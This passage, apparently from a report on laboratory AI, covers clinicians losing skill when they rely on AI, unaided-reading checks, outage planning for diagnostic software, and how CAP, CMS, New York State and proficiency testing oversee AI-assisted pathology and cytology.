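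|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. A laboratory whose software fails is in the Polish situation, because its reviewers were relying on AI until the failure.

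No comparable measurement appears to exist in pathology or other laboratory work. *Augmentation or erosion*, based on a search of four databases in the summer of 2026, relies on the Polish study alone for its findings on skill loss. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of how cancers grow along nerves, argues that pathologists who leave routine searching to AI may lose the ability to spot subtle cases, but it offers no data. The idea is plausible, because doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths in an experiment that Zhou describes, and a pathologist who waits for a heatmap may well search a slide less too.

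Regular reading without AI is the obvious remedy, and the prostate procedure above includes it in every case. Laboratories that show the AI's answer from the start could hide it in a random 5% of cases until the reviewer has recorded a diagnosis, then reveal it before sign-out so that the patient still benefits. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also recommends periodically reassessing both the model and how well people perform without it.

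The laboratory can also use these readings to track reviewers' skill if it took a baseline before launch. It would need about 200 abnormal cases in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Few reviewers see that many in a year, so the laboratory will usually have to pool their results.

### When the software is down

The laboratory needs a written plan for working without AI, and the plan has to include enough people. At the reading speeds in the AICyte study described earlier, 300 slides take 3.7 hours with the software and 11.4 hours without. Cytologists may also reach the legal workload limit after fewer slides, because a Pap slide that would have counted as half with a screening device counts in full when read by hand.

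So the plan should state which cases go first, which can wait, and which the laboratory will send elsewhere. A laboratory that uses a learned model to release blood counts can fall back on its written rules, but these will probably hold more results for review, as they did in the Thai study described earlier. The rules also have to be up to date, so the laboratory should test them once a year even if it hasn't needed them.

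A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one. If the software stops analysing slides but the display keeps working, reviewers may take the absence of marks as a negative result. The screen should distinguish "nothing found" from "not analysed", and staff should check this by disconnecting the software in a test system.

When the service returns after an outage, the laboratory can run the software on the cases it reported in the meantime. A pathologist should promptly review any serious disagreement, because the patient may need a corrected report. The laboratory also gets a set of unaided readings without having to arrange them.

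### How CAP writes its checklists

CAP inspects many US laboratories on the government's behalf, using checklists that it updates every year. Volunteer pathologists do much of the drafting. For the edition published in December 2025, CAP formed a team from committees under three of its councils to revise the section on digital pathology (Newitt, 2026). A member of the checklists committee told Newitt that one reason was to keep up with changes in algorithms and AI.

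Most checklist items belong to phase one or phase two, with phase two reserved for problems that could seriously affect patients or staff. The new item on prospective risk management, GEN.20315, is in phase zero, which according to Newitt means that CAP is only collecting data on it for now and doesn't require it for accreditation. It would be unwise for a laboratory to introduce an algorithm without assessing what could go wrong, but this item alone wouldn't result in a deficiency.

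The revised section covers images and data that staff review away from the laboratory, and factors that affect image quality. The chair of CAP's accreditation council told Path News Network (2025), CAP's podcast, that laboratories must link each scanned slide securely to the right patient, and validate or verify images they send elsewhere. They must also include digital pathology in their quality management, for example by monitoring system availability, scanning failures, and differences between readings on glass and on screen.

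None of those examples measures how well people catch an algorithm's errors. A summary of the checklists from CAP (2025) lists digital image analysis, whole slide imaging and the validation of test methods, but it doesn't mention AI by name. The edition's new disclaimer about AI only tells laboratories not to use AI to manipulate the text of CAP's checklists.

CAP's *News and Updates for Laboratories* listed no 2026 edition as of late November 2026. The last edition came out in December, so laboratories should check for a new one before relying on these details.

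### What an inspector asks for

CAP normally inspects a laboratory every two years, using a team from another laboratory. Between these inspections, the laboratory must inspect itself. CAP no longer requires it to submit a form confirming this, but the inspection team can ask for the findings and the plans for correcting them. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals as a whole, and those it accredits may now get up to 14 days' notice.

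For an AI-assisted test, an inspector is likely to ask for the validation study, the director's approval, the written procedure and the training records. The inspector may then pick a few patients and trace each case from the specimen to the report, checking who reviewed it and which software version was running. A laboratory with two weeks' notice may have time to find a missing signature page, but it can't honestly produce two years of monitoring data that it never collected.

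Newitt reports that if someone reviews a case at a remote site, the patient's report must identify the site by its address or a code. Since March 23, 2026, CMS has required a separate CLIA certificate for any outside location where staff review digital cytology images. Pathologists can still read digital biopsy images from home under the main laboratory's certificate.

New York State Department of Health requirements for digital slides, in force since February 2026, include a validation, approved by the laboratory director, showing that the image includes all the tissue visible on the glass. The laboratory must also be able to rescan a slide when the pathologist asks. The accompanying guidance says that AI which helps with diagnosis "may require approval" from the FDA. According to the department's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Pathology Standards* (2026), one commenter asked the state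 to delete this statement because of the lawsuit over laboratory-developed tests. The state kept it, explaining that "may" indicates only a possibility. An inspector could therefore reasonably ask a laboratory why it believes its algorithm does or doesn't need authorisation.

All of this is much better evidence that reviews took place than that they work. A pathologist who clicks "agree" after one second leaves the same signature as one who searched the whole slide. Checking a few reports is unlikely to reveal the difference. If the software misses disease in 20 of 10,000 cases, an inspector who picks 20 cases at random has about a 4% chance of including any of the missed ones.

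An inspector could learn more by asking for the latest blind sample of accepted cases, the number of errors found in it and what the laboratory changed as a result. CAP could make this request routine without setting a universal pass mark. ADLM wants CLIA to hold AI tools to the same validation and monitoring standards as traditional tests, which would help with drift. But those standards mostly concern the test, so a laboratory could meet them without measuring its reviewers' performance.

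### What proficiency testing can show

In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. For many blood tests, US laboratories receive five samples three times a year. They must treat these samples like patients' samples, so a laboratory that normally uses AI should use it on them too.

The score covers only the final answer, so a laboratory might do well because its software is accurate or because its reviewers corrected the software's mistakes. If the laboratory stores the AI's original output, it can score that output separately once the organisation has released the correct answers, and see whether the reviewers helped.

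Even then, 15 samples a year reveal little about how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the software is wrong on 2% of samples, and reviewers catch only 40% of its errors. If they never reject a correct answer, the laboratory has an 83% chance of a perfect score for the year. If they catch 90%, the chance is 97%. Reviewers may also take extra care with these samples, as they may in an announced seeded-error test.

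The format limits what the test covers. A slide that arrives already stained can't reveal a problem with the laboratory's own stain. If the organisation sends photographs that the software can't read, staff have to answer without AI, so the score doesn't measure AI-assisted work, though it may still be a useful check on their unaided skill.

### After a deficiency

A laboratory has 30 days to respond to deficiencies that CAP inspectors find. For a phase one deficiency, it must correct the problem and tell CAP how. For a phase two deficiency, it must also send evidence, and CAP won't grant accreditation until the laboratory has corrected the problem. CAP can return without notice to follow up on earlier failures or investigate a complaint.

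CAP doesn't routinely publish inspection findings for individual laboratories, so outsiders can't tell how often inspectors cite problems with AI or whether laboratories are repeating each other's mistakes.

Laboratories often close a deficiency with a revised procedure and proof that staff have read it. That is adequate if the problem was a missing record of the software version. If reviewers had been accepting wrong AI outputs, the laboratory should repeat the seeded-error test after retraining them, and recheck the cases those reviewers accepted to find patients who need a corrected report.
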